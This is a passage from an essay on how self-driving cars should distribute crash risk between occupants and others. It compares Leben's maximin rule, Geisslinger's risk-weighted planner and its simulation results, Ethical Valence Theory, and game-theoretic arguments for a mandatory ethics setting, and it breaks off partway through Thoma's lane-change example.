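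Minimising total harm has a different fault, because it lets many small losses outweigh one person's serious injury. Kauppinen imagines a driver who must either risk permanently damaging a cyclist's arm or cause a rockslide that will destroy a thousand parked cars. He thinks the driver should cause the rockslide, and proposes minimising only "relevant" harms, those serious enough to compete with the other harms at stake. This rule is also impartial. By the same reasoning, no number of late bus passengers could outweigh a cyclist's broken leg.

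### Leben's Rawlsian algorithm

*A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Leben, 2017) developed the rule that favours the worst-off person. The car estimates each person's probability of survival under each manoeuvre, then picks the manoeuvre a self-interested person would agree to in the original position. Like Rawls, Leben assumes this person would use the maximin procedure, which compares the lowest survival probability under each manoeuvre and selects the manoeuvre where it is highest. In the table above, the lowest survival probabilities are 94%, 95% and 93%, so Leben's car eases over.

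Leben argues in *Ethics for Robots* that moral theories are attempts to solve the problem of cooperation among self-interested organisms, and that engineers should judge an algorithm by how well it solves that problem. Someone whom the others would sacrifice whenever that reduced total harm has little reason to cooperate with them, whereas Maximin offers the person with the most to lose the best terms available.

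Keeling rejects Leben's answer in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). A common criticism, which Geisslinger also records, is that maximin gives undue weight to the claims of the worst-off. Suppose that if the car goes straight, one pedestrian has a 10% chance of survival and ten passers-by are unharmed. If it swerves, the pedestrian's chance rises to 11%, but each passer-by's falls to 12%. Leben's car swerves, because the lowest chance of survival is then 11% instead of 10%. Swerving raises the expected number of deaths from 0.9 to about 9.7.

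This example also casts doubt on whether people in the original position would choose maximin. Someone with an equal chance of being any of these eleven people would want the car to go straight, because their chance of dying would then be 8% instead of 88%. Rawls defended maximin for choosing the basic institutions of a society, partly because people behind the veil cannot assign probabilities to the positions they might end up in. But in a crash, the car has at least rough probabilities and a headcount. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people with an equal chance of being anyone would maximise average welfare, which for a fixed group is the same as minimising total harm.

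The original position can therefore support a utilitarian car at least as well as a Rawlsian one. A weaker version of Leben's idea is still defensible, in which the worst-off person's risk gets extra weight but not absolute priority.

### A planner that combines the rules

Geisslinger and colleagues' planner adds several of these rules together into a single score. It starts from a route along the lane and generates candidate trajectories by varying how far the car moves sideways and what speed it reaches. Each trajectory covers two seconds, and the planner generates a new set every tenth of a second.

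To estimate the probability of a collision, a neural network uses up to two seconds of a road user's past positions, the positions of others nearby and a map of the lanes. For each tenth of a second ahead, it outputs an expected position with a bell-shaped probability distribution around it. The planner adds up the probability within the space the car's body would occupy at that moment. If that space contains 2% of a cyclist's distribution, the probability of hitting the cyclist is 2%.

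The planner measures harm as the probability that a collision causes at least a serious injury, meaning level 3 or higher on a standard medical scale. The researchers fitted a logistic curve to the crash records:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Here Δv is the sudden change in the person's velocity, c_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact, and c₀ and c₁ are constants estimated from the data. Pedestrians and cyclists have a separate curve from people inside vehicles, because the same change in velocity does more harm to an unprotected body.

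For each trajectory, the planner calculates every road user's risk at each moment and keeps each person's highest value over the two seconds. If every trajectory involves a collision or exceeds the limit on acceptable risk, the planner compares them on risk alone, ignoring comfort and punctuality.

The cost of risk for n road users, in the version from Geisslinger's dissertation, is

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B / n) J_R

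- J_B is the average risk across all road users.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between each pair of road users.
- J_M is the greatest harm anyone might suffer, however unlikely, scaled to be comparable with the other terms. Leben's algorithm, by contrast, takes probability into account.
- J_R adds up each person's risk multiplied by r, that person's share of responsibility for the danger.

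J_B is the total risk divided by n, so subtracting the last term is the same as multiplying each person's risk in J_B by (1 − r). If a cyclist runs a red light and r is 0.3, the cyclist's risk counts for 70% of its full value. The designers keep r below 1 so that nobody's risk drops out and the car never gains by endangering someone who broke a rule. People in motor vehicles always get a small r, which depends on the vehicle's mass, because heavy vehicles bring more danger into traffic.

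Geisslinger and colleagues weighted the planner's principles equally in their tests. For the dissertation, Geisslinger took the weights from an online survey inspired by Rawls's veil of ignorance. The 247 participants answered nine two-option questions without knowing which person in the scenario they would be. Their answers gave w_B = 0.53, w_E = 0.12 and w_M = 0.35, though Geisslinger acknowledges that the sample was not representative.

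These numbers can change what the car does. In the example with the cyclist and the van, death is the worst outcome under every manoeuvre, so J_M is the same for all three and drops out of the comparison. Ignoring responsibility, the survey's weights give

holding its line: 0.53 × 3.5 + 0.12 × 5 = 2.455
easing over: 0.53 × 4.5 + 0.12 × 1 = 2.505
swerving: 0.53 × 7 + 0.12 × 0 = 3.710

and the car narrowly prefers to hold its line. With equal weights of one third, the costs are about 2.83, 1.83 and 2.33, and the car eases over. Both settings are impartial, but the cyclist would have good reason to care which one the manufacturer picked.

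### Bias in the estimates

A planner can give everyone the same weight and still treat some people worse if its estimates of harm are wrong. Geisslinger found, for example, that in American crash records a collision on the driver's side appeared to do more harm than the same collision on the passenger's side, because the driver's seat is occupied more often. Without a correction, the planner would have undervalued the safety of front-seat passengers, so the researchers made the harm model symmetrical.

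Other distortions are harder to remove. The planner has no information about how many people are in another vehicle. Its bell curves extend beyond the edge of the road, where a car is very unlikely to be, so it underestimates the chance of a collision on the road. The neural network may also predict the movements of some road users poorly if its training data contains few people like them.

Leaving age out of the harm estimates stops the car from sorting people by age, but it may still discriminate against older people. They are more easily injured, so a curve fitted to the whole population underestimates the harm an older pedestrian would suffer. Including age would make the estimate more accurate, but many ethical guidelines reject sorting people by age. The engineer Noah Goodall pointed out a similar problem with motorcycle helmets. A car that minimises harm and can recognise helmets would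 hit a rider wearing one rather than a rider without one, which punishes the first rider for taking care.

Regulators therefore could not confirm that a car is impartial just by reading the weights in its code. They would also have to compare its predictions of harm with what happens to different groups of people in real collisions. This difficulty does not favour the alter ego view, since a car that sides with its user needs estimates of harm too.

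### How much harm the planner moved

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios set in cities, on rural roads and on highways. Some came from recordings of real traffic, and researchers had designed others to be especially dangerous. They compared the planner with a selfish one, which minimised risk only to its own vehicle, and a baseline one, which had no risk term. The table shows the total harm from all simulated accidents, using figures from Geisslinger's dissertation. One collision can add at most 1 to a person's total. "All others" includes "vulnerable" road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

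| Planner | Own vehicle | All others | Vulnerable road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Combined, with survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Baseline | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the combined planner reduced harm to vulnerable road users by 56%, from 3.41 to 1.50, and increased harm to its own vehicle by about 6%. Subtracting the vulnerable group's harm from the total for all other road users shows that harm to the rest, mostly people in other motor vehicles, rose from 3.16 to 4.23. The combined planner therefore added about twice as much harm to other vehicles as to its own.

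Most of the benefit to vulnerable road users came from counting the risk to them at all. The planner that minimised total risk protected them almost as well as the combined planner did and caused the least harm overall. Equality alone protected them best but caused 36% more total harm than minimising total risk. Maximin alone left them worse off than the selfish planner did. That result is evidence against a rule that ignores probability, rather than against Leben's algorithm.

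The size of these effects is uncertain because the simulation produced few accidents. In the earlier tests with equal weights, Geisslinger and colleagues found that vulnerable road users faced lower risks than under the selfish planner but suffered about the same harm from actual accidents. Other road users also followed fixed paths whatever the car did, and some drove slowly into the back of it, so the simulation could not meaningfully test the responsibility term.

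A general limit on risk reduced total harm more than changing whom the car favoured. Switching from the selfish to the combined planner reduced total harm by 0.33. Adding a maximum acceptable risk of 0.00001 to the combined planner reduced it by another 3.21, from 15.21 to 12.00, and left each group's share largely unchanged.

### What the passenger gives up

An impartial car may sacrifice its buyer, and many people find it unreasonable to expect anyone to buy one. Kauppinen replies that a buyer accepts only a minute chance of dying to spare a stranger, which is very different from accepting almost certain death to save one. In Geisslinger's simulations, the average risk to the car was about 50% higher under the combined planner than under the selfish one, but the increase was only from 0.0000229 to 0.0000342 on a scale from 0 to 1.

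The buyer also benefits from impartial cars whenever she is on foot. But that benefit comes from other people's cars, so she does best if theirs are impartial and hers is selfish. A society that wants impartial cars therefore has a reason to require them of everyone. The sacrifice may be less unpopular than it sounds. Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, put 189 people through dilemmas in a virtual-reality car and found them surprisingly willing to sacrifice themselves, though nobody was in real danger.

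If impartial cars did put buyers off, slower adoption could lead to more deaths. Berkey (2020) notes wide agreement in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* that automated vehicles will significantly reduce road deaths and injuries. Even an impartial regulator might therefore let cars give their occupants some priority, with the aim of getting safer cars onto the road sooner and saving more people, whoever they were.

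Another objection is that impartiality overlooks what a manufacturer owes its passengers. Keeling notes that a manufacturer might have a special obligation to protect them, and that such an obligation would help determine what the car may do. Companies do owe their customers special care. A bus company owes good brakes and a competent driver to its own passengers, but not to a rival's. It does not owe its passengers a driver who will mount the pavement to spare them a collision, because an agreement between a company and its customer cannot reduce what either owes a pedestrian who had no part in it.

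Kauppinen allows that special obligations sometimes override fair distribution. Parents, for example, may not have to direct a danger towards their own child, even if the child caused it. A manufacturer's relationship with its customers is a poor parallel because it is based on payment. If payment could create the same kind of obligation, anyone with enough money could buy priority over strangers. The manufacturer's duty is strongest where it puts no burden on other people, as with better airbags, or where the alternatives are otherwise exactly balanced.

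### Should those who create the danger bear it?

Some philosophers think that weighing everyone equally is too generous to occupants, who chose to set a heavy machine in motion and gain from the trip. Kauppinen bases this view on work about self-defence, in which people can become "liable" to harm, meaning that they lose the right not to be harmed in a particular way, even if they don't deserve harm or aren't to blame.

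In Kauppinen's main example, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall into the path of Ricky's truck. It is too late to brake, and Ricky can avoid them only by steering onto the footpath, where Sven is walking back from lunch. Minimising harm would mean hitting Sven. Kauppinen thinks this would be wrong, because the harm from the students' fun should not fall on someone who had no part in it. In a contrasting case, three marathon runners follow a misleading sign off a closed course and leap in front of a car. They could not have known they were creating a danger, so they are not liable, and the driver should save the greater number.

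Kauppinen holds that people are liable if they voluntarily did something they should have known might create a serious risk, and could reasonably have avoided doing it. Careful users of self-driving cars usually meet these conditions. In one example, Jerry maintains his car well, but a freak event sends it off the road towards Janey, who is sunbathing. The car can either hit her or crash into a ravine with him inside. Jerry chose to travel by car and Janey did nothing risky, so Kauppinen concludes that the car should by default put most of the risk on Jerry. Since his liability is slight, the car might choose at random, with perhaps a 4/5 chance of risking his life and a 1/5 chance of risking hers.

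Critics reply that Jerry did only what other users do and was simply unlucky. Kauppinen agrees that Jerry is not to blame, but maintains that he is still liable because he took a gamble that Janey did not. Scanlon's test partly supports this, since people have a weaker complaint about a risk if they had a real opportunity to avoid it, and Jerry could have stayed at home.

In *The Immoral Machine* (2019), John Harris criticises the Moral Machine experiment, a very large online survey that asked people whom a car should spare. He denies that public approval could give anyone a moral licence to program cars to kill people outside them to save the occupants. He also discusses *R v Dudley and Stephens*, an English case from 1884 in which two shipwrecked sailors killed and ate a cabin boy to stay alive. The court rejected their plea of necessity and convicted them of murder. The ruling is awkward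 for Contissa and colleagues, who rely on the necessity defence to protect users who choose an egoistic setting.

The argument from liability does not apply equally to all occupants. A child in the back seat did not choose the trip, and someone whose disability leaves no other way to travel may have had no reasonable alternative. Neither is liable under Kauppinen's own conditions. When two cars collide, the occupants of both have usually accepted the same risk, so there is no reason to favour either side. Bystanders also benefit from traffic through deliveries and ambulances, though Janey gains nothing from Jerry's trip. This weakens the claim that only the occupants gain.

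Applying the principle to people outside the car is harder still. To distinguish the reckless students from the lost runners, the software would have to infer what they knew and intended. Kauppinen doubts that automated vehicles will be able to do this in the near future, and suggests that human drivers might take over where such judgements matter, even though the total number of accidents would probably rise. That would be a lot of harm to accept in order to get some of the hardest cases right. The default for users avoids the problem, because the car can already identify its occupants.

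A car that followed this default would set w below 0.5, so it would not be a strictly impartial mediator, but it would still ignore who people are. If Janey were riding and Jerry sunbathing, the car would put most of the risk on Janey. But uniform occupant priority also ignores identity, because it gives everyone extra protection when they ride and less when they walk. To choose between the two rules, people need a reason for treating riders and bystanders differently that both groups could accept. Kauppinen's reason is that the rider chose to take the risk and the bystander did not, and a rider could accept this on the days when she walks. A defender of occupant priority needs a reason that a bystander could accept too.

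## Giving the passenger limited priority

On positions between these two views, being a passenger counts in a person's favour, but other morally relevant facts can outweigh it. The most detailed of these is the Ethical Valence Theory. Evans, de Moura and colleagues, a team of philosophers and engineers in France, set it out in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020).

### Claims, valences and profiles

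Under the theory, everyone in or near the car has a claim on how it behaves, meaning a reason for it to treat them in a certain way. The worse the injury a person could suffer, the stronger their claim, so a pedestrian usually has a stronger claim than a passenger in the same collision. In ordinary traffic the car can normally satisfy every claim at once. The theory applies when every available manoeuvre would endanger someone or break a traffic rule. If breaking a rule would avoid the harm, the car breaks it. Otherwise it has to decide between the claims.

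A valence adjusts each claim for the kind of road user who holds it. Evans and colleagues illustrate this with a ranking based on studies suggesting that Western societies prefer to spare the young and the vulnerable. Pedestrians under 18 come first, followed by pedestrians over 65, young passengers, old passengers, other adult pedestrians and, last, other adult passengers. A vehicle carrying several people is ranked by how many highly ranked people are in it.

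The third part, the moral profile, is the rule that settles conflicts. Evans and colleagues describe two:

- **Risk-averse altruist:** the car protects the road user with the highest valence, as long as its own passengers do not face severe harm.
- **Threshold egoist:** the car protects its own passengers, as long as nobody with a higher valence faces severe harm.

The passengers' priority comes from the profile, which separates the people inside the car from everyone else. The valences give them no advantage, and in the example ranking passengers come below pedestrians of the same age.

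### Why the passenger's interest is not the only one

Evans and colleagues want a car that is both morally defensible and acceptable to the public. They doubt that a single moral theory can deliver this, because a car that followed one strictly might do things its passengers found monstrous. They also distrust public opinion on its own, since it includes prejudice and selfishness. Passengers expect some loyalty from the car, partly because they see it as acting on their behalf, and a car that people refuse to use cannot make the roads safer. But this expectation supports giving the passenger only limited priority. Evans and colleagues reject "exclusivism", the view that the passenger's interest alone should decide what the car does.

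However, passengers' expectations are a weak basis for giving them priority. Pedestrians also expect things of the car, and wanting priority does not show that passengers are owed it. Showing that would require something like the three-premise argument for the alter ego view.

The theory also rules out adding different people's claims together. Evans and colleagues take this from Scanlon, who holds that only the objections of single individuals count against a principle. The car compares claims one at a time, so no number of small losses can outweigh one grave injury. A drawback is that the number of people affected matters very little. Between people of equal valence, a car that satisfies the strongest claim would spare one person a 50% risk of death even if this left ten others with a 45% risk each.

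The limit on harm to passengers can lead to even worse outcomes. In a case from Berkey, a human-driven bus with 31 people aboard has swerved into the path of an automated car with one occupant, on a road beside a cliff. If the car stays in its lane, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, with a 90% chance of going over the edge. If the car drives into the cliff wall, its occupant has a 10% risk of death and, if he survives, a 50% risk of serious injury. A car with the risk-averse altruist profile would stay in its lane, because hitting the wall would risk severe harm to its passenger, and about 28 people could be expected to die. This happens because the profile excludes outsiders' claims once the passenger's risk passes a fixed point. The ban on adding claims together doesn't explain the result, since each bus passenger's claim is stronger than the occupant's even one against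 one.

### One collision at two speeds

Evans and colleagues consider a case in which a car carrying one young passenger and two adults cannot avoid a collision. It can swerve left into an oncoming Citroën with a young and an old passenger, go straight and hit a young pedestrian, or swerve right into a wall. The pedestrian ranks first, the Citroën second and the car itself third.

They calculate the harm to each party as

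harm = c × Δv

where Δv is again the change in velocity and c is a vulnerability factor, 1 / (1 − P), with P the probability of at least a serious injury. A wall brings the car to a halt, while a pedestrian is assumed to take on the car's full speed without slowing it.

The car may not manage the manoeuvre it attempts. In most cases it has an 80% chance of success and a 10% chance of ending up in each of the neighbouring manoeuvres. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), hitting the pedestrian does the car's passengers no harm, hitting the Citroën does them 8.77 and hitting the wall 15.80. If the car aims straight ahead, their expected harm is therefore

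0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 8.77 + 0.1 × 15.80 = 2.46

The table gives the expected harm to each party at two speeds.

| Speed and manoeuvre | Car's own passengers | Citroën | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s, hit the Citroën | 7.02 | 15.12 | 1.57 |
| 15 m/s, hit the pedestrian | 2.46 | 1.68 | 12.57 |
| 15 m/s, hit the wall | 12.64 | 0 | 1.57 |
| 7.5 m/s, hit the Citroën | 4.08 | 9.76 | 0.56 |
| 7.5 m/s, hit the pedestrian | 1.12 | 1.08 | 4.51 |
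| 7.5 m/s, hit the wall | 4.86 | 0 | 0.56 |

Harm counts as severe above a certain Δv, typically where the chance of serious injury reaches 10%. The limit is 6.94 m/s (25 km/h) for a pedestrian and 7.78 m/s (28 km/h) for people in a frontal crash.

At 15 m/s, all three collisions exceed the harm limits. The altruist cannot spare the pedestrian without severely harming its own passengers, so it protects them instead and hits the pedestrian. The egoist cannot protect its passengers without severely harming somebody of higher rank, so it hits the wall. At 7.5 m/s, hitting the wall or the pedestrian stays below the limits, so the altruist hits the wall instead and the egoist hits the pedestrian. This means a pedestrian is safer in front of the egoist when their life is at stake.

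A single weight gives different results on the same figures. If each vehicle's passengers are treated as one party, the car hits the wall at both speeds when w = 0.5 and the pedestrian at both when w = 0.6. No fixed w produces the egoist's pair of choices. Many people think they may put themselves first in small matters but not when a stranger's life is at stake, and profiles can express this view while the ethical knob cannot. But with profiles, a tiny change in speed can reverse the car's choice. The altruist's car would hit the wall at 27.9 km/h and the pedestrian at 28.1 km/h, although the harm to everyone is almost the same at both speeds.

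The calculation shows how the profiles work but cannot predict how many people they would save. It covers one invented scene, in which the car has exact positions for everyone. Its harm scores are also crude because, unlike those in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner, they barely differ between an unprotected pedestrian and a passenger in a seat belt at similar speeds. A pedestrian struck at 14.1 m/s scores 15.71, and a passenger driven into a wall at 14.2 m/s scores 15.80.

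### A car that does not reason

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) restated the theory in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, where they deny that a car can reason morally. They argue that a computer manipulates symbols without understanding what they refer to, and that no calculation can capture a value such as dignity. They class the car as a "spontaneously acting machine", one that acts without waiting for a command but has no purposes of its own. They give the example of a coffee machine that serves whoever its program selects. If it served young men and never old women, people would rightly see discrimination, even though the machine has no concept of age or sex. The designers would have to constrain what it does.

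Those designers cannot decide who should get the last cup using only transparency, privacy and accountability, which Evans and colleagues call "structural ethics". They need "tactical ethics", rules for sharing out safety or coffee when there is not enough for everyone. The valence theory is meant to supply such rules for cars. If it is right that the car has no moral agency, the car cannot literally be loyal to its user, and its partiality is a decision by the people who design, build and deploy it. The passenger's feeling that the car is her proxy is then one of the facts they should consider.

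The restatement also extends the theory to ordinary driving. In the 2020 version, valences had no effect until a crash was unavoidable. Now the planner multiplies the penalty for coming close to each road user by a weight that reflects that person's valence relative to the passengers'. As a result, the car slows down or leaves more room when it approaches someone with a stronger claim.

The other change is a wider choice of rules for dilemma cases. One, modelled on Rawls, requires the car to follow the traffic code and forbids it to endanger people who had no part in the situation. Within those constraints, it minimises the largest expected harm while keeping everyone else's below a danger limit. This rule would stop a car from mounting the pavement to escape a drifting lorry. An egalitarian rule penalises uneven harm. A utilitarian rule minimises the weighted sum of everyone's expected harm,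 which drops the earlier ban on adding up different people's claims. If the weights are equal, the car is impartial. The theory can now describe almost any position in the debate, which makes it more useful to engineers, but it no longer supports limited priority in particular.

Others have developed related ideas for everyday traffic. In *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) describe a supervisor that prompts the car to replan when its trajectory does not fit the reasons of the people involved. They were concerned with cars that follow traffic rules rigidly where a sensible driver would bend them, and they tested the supervisor in simulation. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) also starts from the problem that people on the road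 prioritize safety, legality and efficiency differently.

### The same priority for everyone

A simpler compromise is to give occupants the same priority in every car, for example by setting w = 0.6. The case for it is that partiality is unfair mainly when only some people enjoy it. Parents may favour their own children because all parents may do so. Likewise, a bystander disadvantaged today will have the advantage when she next takes a car.

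Whether she really gains depends on how often she rides. Let s be the share of her conflicts with automated cars in which she is inside the car that makes the choice. Assuming that her conflicts are otherwise like anyone else's, her overall expected harm is

s × (expected harm when inside) + (1 − s) × (expected harm when outside)

This has the same form as J, with s in place of w, so the common rule with w = s protects her best. A person who is inside the deciding car in 70% of her conflicts does best with w = 0.7, and a person who never rides does best with w = 0. Each one-against-one conflict has one person inside the deciding car and one outside, so the average share is 0.5. Any common rule with w above 0.5 therefore protects frequent riders more by protecting other people less.

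If everyone travels in automated cars and is equally likely to be on either side of a conflict, s is 0.5 for all of them, and occupant priority makes everyone less safe. Suppose a manoeuvre spares a car's own occupant 2 units of expected harm but adds 2.5 for the occupant of another car. At w = 0.6 the car carries it out, because 0.6 × 2 is more than 0.4 × 2.5. Over many trips, each person gains 2 about as often as she loses 2.5. The philosophers Todd Karhu and Tomi Francis suggested that banning occupant-favouring cars might leave every passenger safer than letting everyone have one, in work described in Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar with Todd Karhu* (2019). There is some evidence that people recognise this when they consider every position. The University of Surrey (2022) reports an experiment in which participants with access to all the perspectives were more willing to buy and ride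 in "prosocial" cars than passenger-protective ones, and to spend more on them.

Pedestrians who never ride have the strongest complaint, because the rule puts them at greater risk and never protects them. They also have little influence over the product. *Autonomous vehicles and the ethical tension between occupant and non-occupant safety* (Borenstein, Herkert and Miller, 2020) notes that passengers are the manufacturer's likely customers and people outside the car are not. A company could keep improving its passengers' safety, for which it has better data, and neglect everyone else's. Borenstein and colleagues also criticise proposals that cyclists carry electronic devices to help cars detect them, because this shifts responsibility for safety from the manufacturer to the cyclist.

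People in human-driven cars are in a similar position. Berkey argues that automated vehicles can use far more data in an emergency than a human driver can, so cars that systematically favour their occupants would shift risk onto people in ordinary vehicles, who would tend to be poorer, at least at first. Berkey concludes that no company should be the first to sell such cars, but that once one does, its competitors are probably permitted to follow. The argument would be much weaker if nearly everyone could afford rides in automated vehicles.

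A defender of uniform priority could exempt pedestrians and cyclists and apply the rule only between vehicles. That answers the complaint of people who never ride in cars, but once all cars are automated, everyone would be safer in conflicts between vehicles without the rule. A better defence is that priority for passengers would speed up adoption. A pedestrian could accept w = 0.6 if the alternative was more years of human drivers who endangered her more. This would justify only the smallest priority needed to speed up adoption, and only until most people had switched to automated cars.

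Yoo and Slavkovik, in *Bayesian Game-Theoretic Modeling of Pedestrian-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction*, would allow two types of car, one that puts people outside the car first and one that puts its occupants first. They worry that pedestrians will step out in front of any car that is known always to yield. In their model, the first type is programmed to stop rather than collide, while the second is programmed to accept a minor collision rather than the delay of stopping, so it never yields. If a pedestrian can't tell which type is coming, and being hit is nine times as bad for her as crossing at once is good, she will step out only when more than 90% of cars are the yielding type. Traffic would flow better, but only because some cars were programmed to accept hitting people who misjudged the odds, including children too young to understand the risk.

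### Who sets the valences and thresholds?

Somebody has to choose the numbers or rankings that all these compromises use, and the choice can decide who gets hurt. Evans and colleagues' example ranking uses age, which the proposed German ban on sorting people by personal characteristics would rule out. Suppose it used only the type of road user, with pedestrians above people in vehicles. The Citroën's passengers would then no longer outrank the self-driving car's passengers. At 15 m/s the threshold egoist would hit the Citroën instead of the wall, because that is less harmful to its own passengers and the only person who outranks them, the pedestrian, is not in its path. Expected harm to the people in the Citroën would rise from 0 to 15.12.

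Evans and colleagues accept that the choice is contentious, but reply that the theory was never meant to establish what morality requires. It gives designers and the public two separate means of control, the valence criteria and the profile, and it separates the claim based on physical harm from judgements of social acceptability. Evans and colleagues add in the restatement that valences should reflect considerations such as vulnerability, fairness and liability, rather than a group's popularity, and that designers should keep reviewing them as laws and attitudes change.

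This reply supports using the theory as a tool, because open settings are easier to criticise than weights buried in a planner, and people who disagree about the right setting could still use the theory to compare proposals. But it doesn't answer the original question, because a theory that accommodates many rankings cannot show that any of them is fair to the people it puts last. Surveys cannot fully settle that either. Evans and colleagues themselves note that some cultures give more importance to the old and others to the young, and a ranking based on local opinion would also reflect local prejudices.

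Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) propose a procedure for consulting the public in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*. A "moral authority", typically a legislature or other governing body, appoints people to represent society's values. They rate how relevant various attributes are to a car's decision and suggest missing ones. The car then maximises a weighted sum of the attributes. In a trial, 100 participants rated 11 attributes for a set of traffic scenarios. Their ratings for physical harm, psychological harm, the legality of the car's action and the cost of damage to the car differed significantly between life-or-death situations and ordinary driving. This gives some support to rules that change with the severity of the harm, as the moral profiles do. The ratings also depend heavily on who is consulted. The researchers recruited participants on a university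 campus, and none was over 34, although one of the attributes they rated was a pedestrian's age.

In *Self-Driving Vehicles, Autonomy and Justice*, Bracanović doubts that any ethics setting will prove generally acceptable, partly because passengers and pedestrians differ in significant ways. Bracanović would rather reduce deaths through better technology. The effect of the risk limit in Geisslinger's simulations lends this some support. But better brakes and sensors only make conflicts rarer, and a car that has them still needs a rule for how close to pass a cyclist when there is oncoming traffic.

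## Whether the car decides for one user or for society

Whoever sets the weights in a car's software needs to know whether the car should carry out the decision its user would have made or one that society has made for all cars. In 2017 Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued for a mandatory ethics setting, the same in every car, on the grounds that it is in each user's own interest. They think that letting users choose their own settings would put them in a prisoner's dilemma, where each person does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if all had cooperated.

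### A game with three people and two cars

Pan's slide presentation *Autonomous cars* (2022) gives an example with two people in one car and one in another. Each person is equally likely to be in any of the three seats. A collision is about to kill everyone in one of the cars, and one car chooses which. Under the moral setting, a car minimises deaths, so the person travelling alone dies whichever car chooses. Under the selfish setting, a car saves its own occupants, so one person dies if the car carrying two chooses, and two die if the other car does. If each car is equally likely to choose, selfish cars kill an average of 1.5 people, compared with 1 under the moral setting.

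The same assumptions give one user's risk of dying in such a collision:

| | The other two choose the moral setting | The other two choose the selfish setting |
|---|---|---|
| **She chooses the moral setting** | 33% | 67% |
| **She chooses the selfish setting** | 17% | 50% |

Her setting matters only if she is alone and her car makes the choice, which has a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. In that case the selfish setting saves her and kills the other two. Choosing it therefore lowers her own risk by 1/6 in both columns and raises each of the others' by 1/6, so she chooses it, and the others do the same. Each person's own choice then lowers her risk by 1/6, but the other two people's choices raise it by 2/6, so everyone's risk rises from 33% to 50%. Anyone who switched back alone would raise her own risk to 67%. A law requiring everyone to use the moral setting brings each user's risk back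 to 33%.

### What the argument assumes

The game applies only to users who care enough about their own survival to choose the selfish setting. Someone who counts everyone equally would choose the moral setting whatever others chose, and a population of such people would not need a law. Bonnefon and colleagues' participants fit the game well, because they wanted other people to buy self-sacrificing cars but preferred protective ones for themselves. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* likewise predicts that people would program their cars to save themselves and their families, and calls for laws to prevent this.

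The case for the law also depends on people not knowing which car they will be in. A person who always travels alone dies in every one of these collisions under the moral setting, but in only half of them if everyone is selfish, so she would vote against the law. If both cars carry one person, the moral setting cannot reduce the number of deaths, and the selfish setting only changes who dies. The game leaves out pedestrians, who would have even more reason to want the law because they cannot protect themselves by choosing a selfish setting.

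The example does not require strict impartiality either. A car with one occupant, facing a car with two, sacrifices its occupant as long as w × 1 is less than (1 − w) × 2, which is true for any w below 2/3. If every car used w = 0.6, everyone would therefore face the same 33% as under full impartiality. In other collisions, where the numbers of people at risk are closer, w = 0.6 would cause more deaths, but the game is a much stronger argument against extreme self-preference than against slight self-preference.

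A mandatory setting helps only if users cannot get round it. Under the law, a user who tampered with her software would still cut her risk from 33% to 17%, so someone would have to inspect the cars. A voluntary agreement among manufacturers would face a similar problem, because the first company to break it could sell the car that each customer wants for herself. Road users seldom meet the same stranger twice and cannot see each other's settings, so they would struggle to punish those who cheat, which is how people who deal with each other repeatedly sometimes escape a prisoner's dilemma.

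Finally, the game has a fixed number of self-driving cars. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* suggests that letting users choose might persuade more people to use these cars and so save more lives, at least at first. If the effect were large enough, it could outweigh the loss in the table.

### The moral proxy problem

In Gogoll and Müller's argument, users accept a common rule because it makes each of them safer. In such cases, it hardly matters whether engineers design the car for its user or for society, because both designs would follow the same rule. Thoma argues that the two designs can require different rules even when nobody is selfish.

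Thoma asks whether a machine acts for a low-level agent, such as its user, or a high-level agent, such as a designer or regulator, and calls this the moral proxy problem. The answer determines whether designers frame the decision as one car's choice or as a rule for the whole fleet.

Whether the car decides for one user or for society may make no difference in practice, for two reasons. First, when the cars' choices affect one another, as in the game, users have their own reasons to accept a coordinated rule. Thoma also gives the examples of fuel-efficient driving, which limits emissions, and a shared driving style that prevents traffic jams. Second, when the choices are independent, it seems that whatever is right for one car must be right for a thousand cars in the same position. Thoma thinks the second reason fails once the outcomes are uncertain.

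### Averages and worst cases

Engineers usually aim to build systems that choose by expected value, as the weighted formula does with expected harm. Such a system is risk-neutral, meaning that it compares options only by their average outcome, however widely the possible outcomes are spread. A risk-averse person accepts a worse average to avoid the worst outcomes. She might, for example, take £100 for certain over a 50% chance of £300, although the gamble is worth £150 on average.

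Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, can explain this preference about money, because the second and third £100 may be worth less to her than the first. It cannot explain a similar preference about lives if every life counts the same. Thoma calls risk aversion that the theory cannot explain "pure" risk aversion, and holds that reasonable people differ in how much of it they have.

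In Thoma's main driving example, a self-driving car is in the left lane of a British dual carriageway, approaching a person who is stumbling at the side of the road. Another car, with two people in it, is coming up from behind in the right lane. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, there is a 0.3% chance that the person will trip into its path and die. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills both people in the other car. Its own passenger is safe either way. The expected deaths are

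staying: 0.003 × 1 = 0.003
changing lanes: 0.001 × 2 = 0.002

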